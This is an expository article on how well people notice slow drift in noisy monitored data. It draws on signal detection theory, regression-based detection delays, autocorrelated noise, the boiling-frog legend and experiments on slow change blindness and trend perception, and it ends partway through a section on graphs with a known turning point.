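# How well people notice gradual trends and slow deterioration in monitored data

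## What a slow change is and why noise hides it

People who monitor a process often have to judge whether it is getting worse, as when a nurse tracks a patient's weight or a manager tracks the share of orders that go out wrong. Some declines are tiny from one reading to the next but large over months, and the readings also vary for unrelated reasons. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such changes, and statisticians have worked out the earliest that anyone could detect them. Ecologists and sociologists have described whole professions that got used to worse conditions. These fields often use different words for the same thing, so this section starts by defining terms.

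Suppose a driver records a car's fuel consumption at every fill-up. One tyre has a slow leak, and consumption rises by an amount too small to see at any single fill-up. This is *drift*, a change that builds up in small increments over many readings. If the driver fits a roof box instead, consumption jumps between one fill-up and the next and stays up, which is a *step change*. Traffic and hills move the figure up and down without any lasting change in the car, and this reading-to-reading variation is *noise*. Some noise comes in runs because cold weather raises consumption and cold weeks tend to follow one another, so high readings tend to occur together. Statisticians call this *serial dependence*, or autocorrelation. The *baseline* is the consumption the driver considers normal for the car. If the leak starts in March and the driver first correctly says in June that something is wrong with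 the car, the *detection delay* is three months.

Drift and a step change follow different paths but can reach the same size. The leak and the roof box could both end up raising fuel use by 10%. Real records often contain both, and then one can hide the other. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, analyzed this problem for atmospheric measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet light. They found that a sudden shift in the level of the record, for instance when a station replaces its instrument, can increase the time needed to establish a trend by 50% or more.

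Detection delay can be misleading by itself because it leaves out false alarms. A driver who suspects a leak at every fill-up will catch a real one within days, but will also have made a needless trip to the garage every month.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the usual way to separate how well people detect a change from how readily they report one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a weight's felt heaviness varies from one lift to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. The lighter of two weights will therefore sometimes feel heavier, and a person who picks the wrong one is reporting what they felt rather than guessing. Someone who monitors data faces both this internal noise and the noise in the readings.

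An observer might look at many records of weekly readings, some from a process that is getting worse and others from a stable one, and answer "worse" or "not worse" for each. Calling a worsening record worse is a hit, and calling it not worse is a miss. Calling a stable record worse is a false alarm, and calling it not worse is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of worsening records that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of stable records that are false alarms. Subtracting each from one gives the miss and correct-rejection rates, so these two rates describe the observer's whole performance.

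The theory assumes that every record gives the observer some amount of evidence for a decline, on a continuous scale. Worsening records give more evidence on average than stable ones, but by chance a few stable records give a lot and some worsening ones give hardly any, so the bell curves for the two kinds of record overlap. The observer says "worse" when the evidence passes a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the observer tells real change from no change, regardless of how ready they are to report it. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a value from its average). An observer who becomes more willing to report a decline lowers the criterion without changing the curves.

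Both quantities follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. The number c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for an observer who says "worse" easily and positive for one who wants strong proof. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the stable curve has an average of 0 and the other curve an average of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is at 0.5. The observer then has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5.

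The encyclopedia describes two people with the same d′ and different criteria. Each studies 25 faces and then has to pick them out from among 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, so the second person's memory is no worse, even though percent correct is 84 for the first and 74 for the second. The table applies these figures to people watching for a decline and adds two more observers.

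| Observer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports readily | 98% | 2% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Wants strong proof | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two observers in the table miss the same number of declines. One detects declines about as well as anyone in the table but is reluctant to report them, while the other can't detect them at all. Their false alarms distinguish them, and false alarms can only occur in records where nothing declines, so an experiment on noticing decline needs some of those records. If every record gets worse, a participant who always answers "worse" scores 100%.

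The right remedy depends on whether people cannot see a change or see it but wait to report it. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias, meaning that the inspectors move their criterion, although it can look like fading attention. They add that the remedies for this would fail if sensitivity had dropped instead. Better data or a clearer display helps people who cannot see the change. For people who see it but wait, the consequences of speaking up or their estimate of how often declines happen has to change. A high criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, because demanding strong proof is sensible where declines are rare and every alarm stops a production line.

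Nearly every d′ in this field is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation, and a plain yes-or-no task cannot test that condition. Researchers who doubt it ask for confidence ratings instead, use them to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over a range of criteria, and measure sensitivity by the area under the resulting curve.

### A system that handles 500 cases a week

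A system such as a claims office or a piece of software might handle 500 cases a week and get 2% of them wrong. If its error rate then rises by 0.05 percentage points a week for 40 weeks, it reaches 4%, twice the starting level. The weekly count rises from about 10 errors to about 20, or by one error every four weeks.

If each case goes wrong independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the error rate over n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula for proportions in SigmaZone's *math details*, the documentation for a charting program. With p at 2% and n at 500, this is about 0.63 percentage points, or roughly three errors. A week at the old level therefore typically has 7 to 13 errors, but the count often falls outside that range. The weekly rise is 0.05 percentage points, about 0.08 of a standard deviation.

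With a d′ of 0.08, an observer who knew the old error rate exactly, and had to decide from a single reading whether the rate had gone up by one week's worth, would be right about 52% of the time with a neutral criterion, compared with 50% by guessing. Comparing each week with the one before doesn't work either, because in the early weeks the error count rises about 48 times in 100, falls about 43 times, and otherwise stays the same. If the same two-point increase had happened all at once, the first reading after it would have averaged about 3.2 standard deviations above the old level, and hardly anyone would need statistics to see that.

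The way to see the drift is to use all the weeks together. The standard tool is a regression, which fits the straight line that comes closest to the readings and then compares its slope with the slope that noise alone might produce. Saylor Academy's *Inferential Statistics for b and r*, an open course text, gives the standard error of the slope b, that is, the typical size of its chance error, as

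SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the readings around the line and x is the week number. For n weeks in a row the sum under the root equals n(n² − 1)/12, so the standard error is close to s√12 / n^(3/2). The t value is the slope divided by its standard error. By common convention a t value beyond about 2, in either direction, counts as evidence of a real trend, because a stable process gets there only about one time in twenty. With the noise held fixed at 0.63 points, the example gives these figures:

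| Weeks of drift | Error rate reached | Standard error of slope (points a week) | Expected t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.069 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.024 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 4.0% | 0.009 | 5.8 |

The t value grows with the 3/2 power of the number of readings, n, for two reasons. More readings average out more noise, which contributes a factor of √n, and a longer span makes the slope estimate more precise, which contributes a further factor of n. Doubling the number of weeks therefore multiplies the t value for the same slope by 2.8. But the early weeks provide almost no evidence of a trend. After ten weeks the error rate is already a quarter above its old level, yet a slope that steep turns up by chance in about one stable record in four.

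After twenty weeks the expected t value is 2.06, just under the exact threshold of 2.10 for a record of that length. Noise moves the fitted t value by about 1 in either direction, so even a full regression would miss the decline in roughly half of all systems with exactly this trend. By then the error rate has reached 3%, and the system has made some 50 more errors than it would have made at the old rate. Weatherhead and colleagues require a 90% probability of passing |t| > 2, and they show that for that, the trend must be about 3.3 times its own standard error. In the example that takes 27 or 28 weeks, when the error rate is near 3.4%.

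These estimates are somewhat generous because the noise grows as the proportion rises from 2% towards 4%. At 4%, the weekly standard deviation is about 0.88 points. Allowing for this growth lowers the t value to about 1.8 after 20 weeks and 4.8 after 40.

Serial dependence is a bigger problem, because it produces runs of high or low readings that look like trends. Weatherhead and colleagues model the noise in each reading as a fraction φ of the previous reading's noise plus a fresh random part. For the same overall amount of noise, this increases the standard error of the slope by a factor of about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 1.73 for a moderate φ of 0.5. In the 500-case example, the expected t value then falls to about 1.2 after 20 weeks and 3.4 after 40, and the wait for a 90% chance of detection grows from about 27 weeks to nearly 40, almost the whole length of the decline. In an example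 from Weatherhead and colleagues, a trend of 5% per decade in monthly data with 10% noise takes 16.3 years to detect with independent readings and 23.4 years with φ at 0.5.

An analyst who ignores the dependence gets a standard error that is too small and sees significant trends that aren't there. Allowing for it requires estimating φ first, which also takes time. For ozone readings from a station at Tateno, the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues gives a wait of about 14 years, but if φ were estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years.

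Noise can also mislead people about a system that really is getting worse. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* points out that even a long series of random numbers may have segments with a short-term trend. It also notes that the surface temperature record since 1850 contains downward stretches of 10 to 15 years, despite its unmistakable long-term warming. Someone who looked only at one of those stretches would have real data suggesting that the long-term trend was not upward.

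The regression also has the advantage of starting in the week when the drift starts, a date that a person rarely knows. Someone who fits a line through a long stable period as well gets a flatter slope and detects the drift later. Control charts, which add up evidence reading by reading to detect slow changes, are affected by the same noise. Given these limits, an observer who hasn't reported a problem with the 500-case system by week 12 has not overlooked anything that the error figures could have shown. But if the observer still hasn't reported one by week 35, when the rate is near 3.8% and the readings are in plain view, there must be some explanation other than noise.

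### The boiling frog

The best-known account of that other explanation is the story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but stay in slowly warming water until it cooks. Speakers have used the story to warn about the Cold War, climate change and the loss of civil liberties.

The boiling frog story has some basis in 19th-century physiology. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz found that a frog without a brain stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 reported intact frogs that did not try to escape. William Thompson Sedgwick argued in 1888 that the heating rates explained the disagreement. Goltz had heated his water by about 3.8 °C a minute and Heinzmann by less than 0.2 °C. In two of Fratscher's trials, the water took well over two hours to warm by 16 to 18 °C, and the frogs died without leaving.

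Modern biologists reject the story. Douglas Melton of Harvard said in 1995 that a frog put into boiling water dies and that one in cold water jumps out before it gets hot. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians handle heat, called the legend "entirely incorrect". Frogs that he and others warmed by about 1 °C a minute grew more and more active and escaped if they could. In a 2018 test in São Paulo, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs left a dry container, at about the same body temperature whether the heating was fast or slow. The slowest heating in that test was still a little faster than Fratscher's, so no one has directly repeated his trials. But the general claim that frogs sit still when heated gradually is wrong.

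Frogs are a poor model for people who read data, because the water in those experiments warmed steadily, with almost no noise, and the frogs had no record to look back on. In the 500-case system, noise alone hides the change for about half a year, before anyone's attention or judgement matters.

### Five views of why people miss or tolerate decline

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for what else goes wrong, and more than one can apply to the same case.

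- Slow change escapes attention: people notice change through the jolt between one moment and the next, and drift never supplies a jolt, so a large total change can pass unseen.
- People read noisy trends about as well as the data allow, and most apparent blindness is weak evidence; in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* (2023), for instance, the up-or-down judgments that 3,943 educated participants made of noisy scatterplots followed the t value that a statistician would compute.
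- People misjudge how likely change is, because they attend to the latest signals and give too little weight to how noisy the signals are and how often the system changes, a pattern known as system neglect.
- The idea of normal moves with the data, so that people compare a bad month with the slightly less bad month before it and a worsened state comes to count as the baseline.
- Organisations see the decline and accept it, through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard.

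## The view that slow change escapes attention

People notice most changes without looking for them. When a lamp goes out or a car pulls away, the eye picks up a flicker or movement, which automatically draws attention to that spot. Vision researchers call this brief signal a *transient*, and a sound that suddenly stops or jumps in pitch produces one too. Slow drift produces no transient, or one too weak to draw attention, so people can discover it only by comparing what is there now with a memory of what was there earlier. That memory may be too vague, or they may never have stored it because nothing seemed to be happening at the time. If so, an alert, willing observer could miss a large change while looking straight at it.

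The idea grew out of work on *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes when something hides the transient (the brief visual signal a change normally produces). In a typical experiment, the researcher shows a photograph, blanks the screen for about a tenth of a second, then shows the photograph again with something changed. Observers often can't find the change even when searching for it, though nearly everyone sees it without the blank. Rensink (1997) argued that attention is the key factor in seeing a change, and that transients matter because they play a large part in drawing attention.

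### Photographs that change over twelve seconds

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people miss slow changes even without a blank, blink or eye movement, which researchers had for some years assumed was necessary. They dissolved one photograph into another that differed in one respect, over 12 seconds and in 144 steps too small to see individually. In the first experiment an object, such as the chimney of a house, faded in or out, and in the second an object changed colour. Observers knew that something would change, searched for it, and then clicked where they thought it had happened.

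One comparison group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the second picture. Another saw the first picture change instantly to the second. A guessing group saw only one picture and clicked on whatever they thought the researchers might have altered.

| What changed | Gradually, over 12 seconds | Behind a blank screen | Instantly | Guessing |
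|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or vanished | 64% | 57% | 97% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 31% | 41% | 92% | 20% |

When objects appeared or disappeared, the difference between the gradual and blank-screen groups could easily be due to chance. When colours changed, people found more changes if a blank interrupted the picture than if they watched the whole change. Simons and colleagues had predicted that colour changes would shift the comparison in this direction. A half-faded chimney looks wrong in a photograph, which may give the change away, but a car halfway between two colours looks normal.

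Every trial contained a change, so a click in the right place is better evidence than a simple "yes, I saw it", because it takes some idea of where the change was. A correct click could still be lucky, however. If people who saw nothing clicked as accurately as the guessing group, then only about 14% of the gradual colour changes were really seen, compared with 26% of those behind a blank.

Simons and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for why an interruption would help. They suggest that people expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they watch the picture without trying to memorise it. People who expect a blank know that they will have to remember the first picture, so they study it. Partway through a pilot study, one participant worked this out for herself and began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the end of the film and then look again.

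The colour result is weak evidence that slowness itself makes a change harder to notice. Each group had 12 people, and the difference is only just significant at the 5% level. Simons and colleagues also point out that the two conditions differ in how much of the change a person can see between glances. Someone who looks just before and just after a blank sees the whole change, while the same two glances during a dissolve show only a small part of it. The experiments do show that people searching for a change can fail to find it for 12 seconds, even though most people see the same change at once when it is sudden.

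### Colour changes that almost nobody reports

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, obtained much lower detection rates with larger changes. Each 20-second video showed a cartoon scene in which a large object or surface near the centre, such as a car or a floor, faded from one colour to another over the middle 16 seconds. Each video also contained one to three changes that took a second each, such as a rocket flipping direction. The researchers recruited participants online and told them that features of the image might change and that they should look for changes, but did not mention slow changes. Afterwards, participants described what they had noticed in their own words.

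In the first experiment, 923 people watched one video each and reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. Hardly anyone reported a fade from yellow to orange, while about a quarter reported one from blue to yellow. In Experiment 2a, 82 people watched five videos each, giving 410 chances to notice a slow change. Only three people noticed one, once each, so the detection rate was 0.7%, compared with 58% for the quick changes in the same videos.

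Frey and colleagues drew the videos for Experiment 2a from six whose slow change nobody had spotted in the first experiment, so the 0.007 shows how blind people can be to videos selected in this way. The 12% is a better guide to slow colour changes in general. The comparison with the quick changes is also loose, since those involved different objects. A small control experiment gives a cleaner comparison. For three of the yellow-to-orange videos, none of 50 people had reported the slow fade, but when the same colour change took one second, nearly 80% of 32 new viewers reported it.

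Frey and colleagues also tested whether something other than slowness explained why people missed the changes. In case people had been looking at the wrong part of the picture, the researchers had 50 new participants fix their eyes on a central mark at the beginning and end of each video. One of them noticed a slow change. In case the quick changes had distracted people, another 58 participants each watched three videos with no quick changes. Four of them noticed a slow change, or 2.3% of viewings. Frey and colleagues do not rule out that viewers search for sudden events out of habit, even when there are none.

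In signal detection terms, a low rate of free reports could mean poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, because someone who faintly suspects that the floor has changed may not bother to type it in. Simons and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring every participant to click. The size of the effect in the colour videos probably reflects both poor sensitivity and a strict criterion.

### What observers keep in memory

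The simplest version of the view is that viewers store nothing of the earlier state, so they cannot compare it with the current one. Later experiments show that they do store something.

In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the viewpoint of a scene one degree at a time. Viewers often came to treat a clearly different viewpoint as the original one. Yet those who missed the whole rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to its starting position in a single step. Their memory of the scene had updated as it rotated, even though they hadn't noticed the rotation.

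Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested what this memory contains in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*. They showed viewers the same kind of colour-fade video and covered the picture as soon as it ended. The picture then reappeared with the object in its starting colour, its final colour or an unrelated one, and viewers said whether it matched what they had seen immediately before the cover. The cover was plain grey, which leaves the eye's brief trace of the image intact, or a busy cartoon, which erases it.

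After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the starting colour. After the cartoon they accepted both about equally often, but they mostly rejected a colour from the other side of the colour wheel. Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers hold a precise memory that fades within moments and a coarse, lasting one, such as "yellowish". Even a person who compared the two memories would not find the change. The difference between the two covers was statistically clear in a first experiment with 205 people but not in a second with 417, so the division into two memories is less certain than the poor detection. Detection was just as poor in the second experiment, where 14 people mentioned the slow change and half of their descriptions were ambiguous. In a further experiment the object kept one colour throughout, and none of the 308 participants falsely reported a slow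 change.

If people miss slow fades because they remember colours only coarsely, they should notice a fade that leaves the "yellowish" range altogether, say from yellow to purple. Frey and colleagues make this prediction but did not test it in the memory experiments. It would fit the finding that people noticed fades between distant colours more often in the videos. It would also mean that drift stays hidden only until it is large enough to notice with even a vague memory of how things used to be.

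The newest proposal places the problem earlier, in perception itself. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) had people watch a cartoon couch whose hue moved steadily around the colour wheel for up to 40 seconds. The film stopped at a random moment, and viewers picked the couch's colour from the wheel. They chose colours from earlier in the film. Those who had watched for the full 40 seconds picked, on average, the colour from about 13 seconds earlier in one experiment and 27 seconds earlier in another. In the latter experiment, the researchers had told everyone to pay attention to the couch, and 43 of 198 people said they had noticed its colour change.

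Frey and Whitney propose that the visual system blends what it sees now with what it saw just before, which keeps the world looking stable but hides slow change. They call this blending serial dependence, meaning a bias in perception and not the autocorrelation of readings. When the couch abruptly turned into a boat of the same hue just before people were asked about the colour, the average error shrank from 18 degrees of hue to about 6, as expected if the blending is tied to a particular object. It is harder to rule out that people formed an idea of the couch's colour early on, stuck to it, and looked afresh at the boat. People who noticed no change chose colours very close to the starting colour, which fits either explanation.

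If this account is right, paying closer attention is less likely to help people notice slow change in monitored data. Frey and Whitney argue that attention may even strengthen the blending of past and present. In their laboratory version, 12 people judged the couch about 195 times each, knowing that its colour could change. Their answers still leaned toward the past, though by less.

### A voice that drifts by three semitones

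Hearing experiments come closest to separating people who expect a change from people who don't. Listeners recruited online heard someone read a story for a little over 100 seconds. During the reading, the pitch of the voice rose or fell smoothly by three semitones, the distance from a piano key to the third key along. In the first experiment, 80 people counted the reader's breaths while they listened, and 38 of them (47.5%) gave no sign afterwards of having noticed the change in the voice.

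Many listeners missed the change even when they did not have to count. In a second experiment, 80 new listeners only had to listen and be ready for questions, and 43 (54%) noticed the change. Another 80 heard the same recordings after the researchers told them to listen for a gradual change in pitch, and 67 (84%) noticed it. A third experiment confirmed that the change was large enough to hear. Listeners compared the story's first and last sentences back to back and judged correctly 95% of the time whether the pitch was the same (d′ = 3.2).

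One sentence of instruction raised the share of listeners who reported the change by 30 percentage points, and most of that gain looks like real detection. Nobody in the first two experiments heard a voice with a constant pitch, so the warning may simply have made listeners readier to report a change. But in that case, many of the extra reports should have given the wrong direction. Of the 80 alerted listeners, 63 both noticed the change and knew which way the pitch had gone, compared with 32 of the 80 who were only listening.

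Larger changes were also easier to notice in a synthetic voice, where half of the listeners noticed a drift of four semitones and 72.5% noticed one of six. Simons and colleagues, however, had found no link between the size of a change and the chance of detecting it. Neither result is much help in judging how far a change must go before people notice it, because the researchers kept the duration fixed, so larger changes were always faster too.

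Telling people to expect a gradual change does not always work this well. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, showed students photographs of three actors in which one actor's expression or the colour of one object changed over 12 seconds. The students knew the change would be gradual, and the researchers had explained beforehand what such a change looks like. The students still detected only about 15% of the gradual expression changes and fewer of the gradual colour changes. When the changes were abrupt, students identified 81% to 85% of both kinds.

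The most likely reason for the difference is how specific the warning was. The alerted listeners knew to follow the pitch of a single voice. The students knew only that something among three people and their surroundings would slowly change, and they had 12 seconds to find it. No one has varied the specificity of the warning within a single experiment, so this explanation is an inference from studies that also differ in the sense tested, the duration and the way people reported changes.

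### From scenes to records

Someone who monitors a process is in a different position from most of these participants. Many of the viewers were looking for changes but did not know which object to watch, and half of the listeners in the alerting experiment were not listening for a change. A quality manager usually knows which figure to watch. The figure is also shown as a number, and a person who reads "3.1%" does not see it as last month's 2.9%, so the blending that Frey and Whitney describe should not affect it. If the past readings are on a chart, nobody has to remember them.

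The colour fades and voice drifts all took place within about two minutes and moved steadily in one direction. Transients also work differently in monitored data, because a weekly error rate has no flicker to catch the eye, whether it drifts or jumps. The nearest equivalent is surprise at a number that looks out of line. But noise produces many such numbers, as in the 500-case system, so a person who relies on surprise will be surprised often, and nearly always by noise. The laboratory work therefore offers no direct evidence that people overlook drift in noisy data. Only comparisons of gradual and sudden change in such data can settle whether slowness itself makes a change harder to notice.

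The view fits best where people monitor without a record. A nurse who sees a patient every day, or a supervisor who judges the quality of reports by reading them, can only compare each new impression with a memory, and that memory is probably as coarse as the one Frey and colleagues found for colours. Someone using a screen that shows only today's value is in much the same position, even if the value is exact.

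The voice experiments suggest that appointing someone to oversee a process is not enough. Telling overseers to keep an eye on things and report problems resembles the instructions given to the students and to the listeners who were only told to listen. A more specific instruction, comparable to asking an overseer to watch whether a particular error rate is creeping upward, brought detection to 84%. Real overseers may do worse, since the listeners had heard the warning minutes earlier and had to stay alert for less than two minutes. It is unknown how long the benefit of a warning lasts over months of uneventful monitoring, or how many false alarms it would cause in a process that is fine.

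The back-to-back comparison did better than the warning, at 95%, and requires less vigilance from an overseer. The pilot participant did much the same thing when she closed her eyes during the middle and compared only the beginning and the end. The method also works on noisy figures if several readings are averaged at each end. In the 500-case system, the average error rate in weeks 36 to 40 is 1.75 percentage points higher than in weeks 1 to 5, which is three to four times the gap that noise typically produces. A supervisor without figures could keep a few reports from the first month and read them next to this month's.

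## The view that people read noisy trends about as well as the data allow

Some researchers think that people judge trends well when the whole record is on one graph, which makes its start and end easier to compare. In their account, the visual system takes in the points at a glance and weighs their slope against their scatter, much as a regression does. If they are right, a chart in which a person sees no decline usually contains little evidence of one.

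### Up or down in a tenth of a second

The main evidence is the online test in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*. Each of the 3,943 participants saw 112 graphs, each for a tenth of a second, and answered whether the points went up or down. They then heard a pleasant sound if they were right and an unpleasant one if they were wrong. The researchers generated the points in each graph by adding random scatter to a straight line. The graphs combined seven slopes (three falling, three rising and one flat), four levels of noise and four numbers of points (6, 18, 38 or 66). In the noisiest graphs, the typical scatter of a point was slightly larger than the entire rise of the steepest line.

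Participants did better with steeper lines, less noise and more points, and the t value accounted for nearly all of these effects. The researchers used t, noise and the number of points together to predict the answers. The odds of answering "increasing" changed by a factor of 16 with t, 0.97 with noise and 1.06 with the number of points, where 1 means no effect. So participants gave about the same answers for a few tidy points as for many scattered ones if the t values matched. They took sample size into account when they looked at a graph, although psychologists have often found that people ignore it when they reason about small samples.

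People took longer to judge shallow trends and noisy graphs, but no longer to judge 66 points than 6. They seem to take in the whole cloud of points at once, since inspecting them one by one would have taken longer with more points.

It is harder to say how close this comes to what the data allow. An observer who worked out the fitted slope exactly would answer "up" whenever t was even slightly above zero, and a few participants came close to that. For most, the share of "up" answers rose gradually with t, and the researchers use the steepness of this rise as an index of skill. The median index was 1.26, and 95% of participants fell between 0.20 and 3.18. If the index is the slope of a logistic curve, the median participant picks the direction of the fitted line about 93% of the time when t is 2 and 78% when t is 1.

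By a rough calculation from these figures, the median participant shown the first 20 weeks of the 500-case system would say "up" about nine times in ten, while the fitted line would slope up 98% of the time. At ten weeks, the rates would be about two-thirds and three-quarters. But the test had no "neither" key, so people would also say "up" for half of all stable systems. For telling the worsening system from a stable one at 20 weeks, the median participant's d′ would be about 1.2, compared with 2.1 for the fitted slope. People therefore pick up a good part of the evidence in a glance, but not all of it.

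People also need little training to read trends this way. The researchers gave the test to 87 Himba people in Namibian villages without graphs, and to 27 French six-year-olds who had not yet studied graphs at school. In both groups t was again the only significant predictor of the answers, though their precision was much lower. The median index was 0.32 for the Himba and 0.12 for the children, which corresponds to choosing the right direction about 65% and 56% of the time when t is 2. Among the online participants, those who rated their own statistical knowledge higher did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.21). The online participants had found the test through social media and took it for fun, so typical office workers may well do worse.

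*The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2026) used the same task to study how people judge trends. Twenty people with university training in science or mathematics had their brains scanned while they looked at graphs made of triangles and diamonds. They judged the trend in some blocks and which shape was more common in others, so the difference in brain activity should come from judging the trend rather than from seeing the points. In other runs they judged the tilt of objects such as a fork.

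Judging a trend activated an area of the right occipital cortex that also helps detect how an object is tilted, and a right parietal area that is active in mathematical tasks. Activity varied with the t value, and the parietal response was related to each person's skill with graphs. Ciccione and Dehaene suggest that people see the cloud of points as a single tilted object, which would explain why extra points don't slow them down. However, the sample was narrow, with twenty scientifically trained people, and the location of the activity doesn't show how accurate the judgments are.

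The tilted-object idea also predicts that people will overestimate the steepness of noisy trends. When people draw a trend line through a cloud of points, they tend to follow the cloud's long axis, which is steeper than the regression line in a noisy graph. The two lines always slope in the same direction, so the error doesn't affect judgments of whether a trend is rising or falling, but people will tend to overstate how fast a process is changing.

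### How correlated noise imitates a trend

In all these graphs the noise in each point was independent of the noise in the next. Monitored data often have serial dependence, which makes the ordinary t value misleading, and the more closely people's judgments follow that value, the more they will be misled too.

Suppose a claims office takes ten days on average to settle a claim, and chance events push the weekly average up or down. In the first row of the table, each event affects only its own week. The second row uses the same events, but 80% of each week's noise carries over into the next.

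| | Week 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable office, independent noise | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Stable office, 80% carried over | 10 | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Worsening office, 80% carried over | 14 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

A single bad week, week 5, looks like a blip in the first row, but the same event looks like the start of a lasting problem in the second. A regression gives a t value of 0.6 for the first row and 3.3 for the second, although the office has not changed in either.

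The third row shows the opposite error. This office really is getting slower by half a day every week, from 10 days to 13.5. But a chance event added four days in week 1, and its fading effect offsets the slowdown almost exactly, so the record looks flat for two months. With independent noise, the same event would have affected only the first reading, and the other seven would have climbed steadily from 10.5 to 13.5.

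### Detecting change when the noise is correlated

Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012), in *Change detection under autocorrelation*, measured how well people detect a change when noise carries over from one reading to the next. In their first experiment, 50 participants played trainee flood engineers. Each looked at 60 graphs of water levels over 50 hours and said whether the level in each had risen for good. Participants knew that half of the graphs contained such a rise. It was a single step that came between hours 11 and 40 and averaged 8 units, while the hourly noise had a standard deviation of about 2.2. The researchers carried over none, 40% or 80% of the previous hour's noise.

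| Noise carried over | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c, from the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 6% | 2.06 | +0.5 |
| 40% | 76% | 11% | 1.90 | +0.3 |
| 80% | 77% | 24% | 1.48 | 0.0 |

People found about as many real rises at every level of serial dependence, but false alarms quadrupled as dependence increased. Sensitivity and the criterion both fell. By the formula for c from the first section (last column), people were cautious when the noise was independent and neutral when most of it carried over from one point to the next. (Speekenbrink and colleagues print criterion values that also fall, from −0.40 to −0.50, but the formula does not give negative values for the first two rows.) Participants were less confident when serial dependence was higher, so they had some sense that the task had become harder.

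In a second experiment, 70 students judged graphs in which each reading depended on the two before it, which can produce wave-like patterns. The waves did not detectably impair their judgments. Sensitivity was lowest when both dependences were positive, with a d′ of 1.65 and 14% false alarms. In the other conditions, d′ was between 2.0 and 2.2.

To judge whether people do about as well as the data allow, the most useful comparison is with a statistical model that was given the process used to make the graphs. For every series, the model compared the evidence for a rise with the evidence for no rise, allowing for serial dependence. It found 92% of the rises but raised false alarms on 16% of the stable series, and more often when serial dependence was positive. So the data would lead even a well-informed observer to raise some false alarms. Calculated from the average rates over the two experiments,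 d′ was about 2.4 for the model and about 1.9 for people, so people again fell short, but not by a wide margin.

Speekenbrink and colleagues also tested which rule people were using. A simple rule best described the answers of 47 of the 50 people in the first experiment and 61 of the 70 in the second. Under this rule, the viewer finds the step that best fits the graph and calls it real if it is large enough compared with the scatter around it. No one's answers were best described by a rule based only on the biggest jump between neighbouring readings.

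This finding suggests another explanation for the fall in the criterion. The simple rule ignores serial dependence, and correlated noise produces bigger apparent steps, so someone who applied the rule with a fixed threshold would raise more false alarms as dependence grew. Speekenbrink and colleagues describe people as accepting weaker evidence when the task gets harder, but people may never have decided to lower their standard. If so, telling them to be more careful would reduce false alarms but also make them miss more real changes.

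### Graphs with a known turning point

Other experiments have shown viewers graphs with a marked event partway along, such as the start of a treatment, and asked whether the readings changed afterwards. In an early one, Matyas and Greenwood (1990) found false-alarm rates typically over 40%. But the formula that generated those graphs added a rise after the event whenever the noise was correlated, even in graphs meant to show no effect.

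Two later experiments corrected this. In one, 50 adults recruited online judged graphs of a child's aggressive behaviour over 20 days, with a move to a new classroom after day 10. The other tested 46 graduate students, mostly from behaviour analysis, where researchers often judge treatments from such graphs. Everyone first practised on 40 graphs with feedback, then judged 80 test graphs and bet points on each answer. Half of the test graphs contained a lasting shift as large as the standard deviation of the noise.

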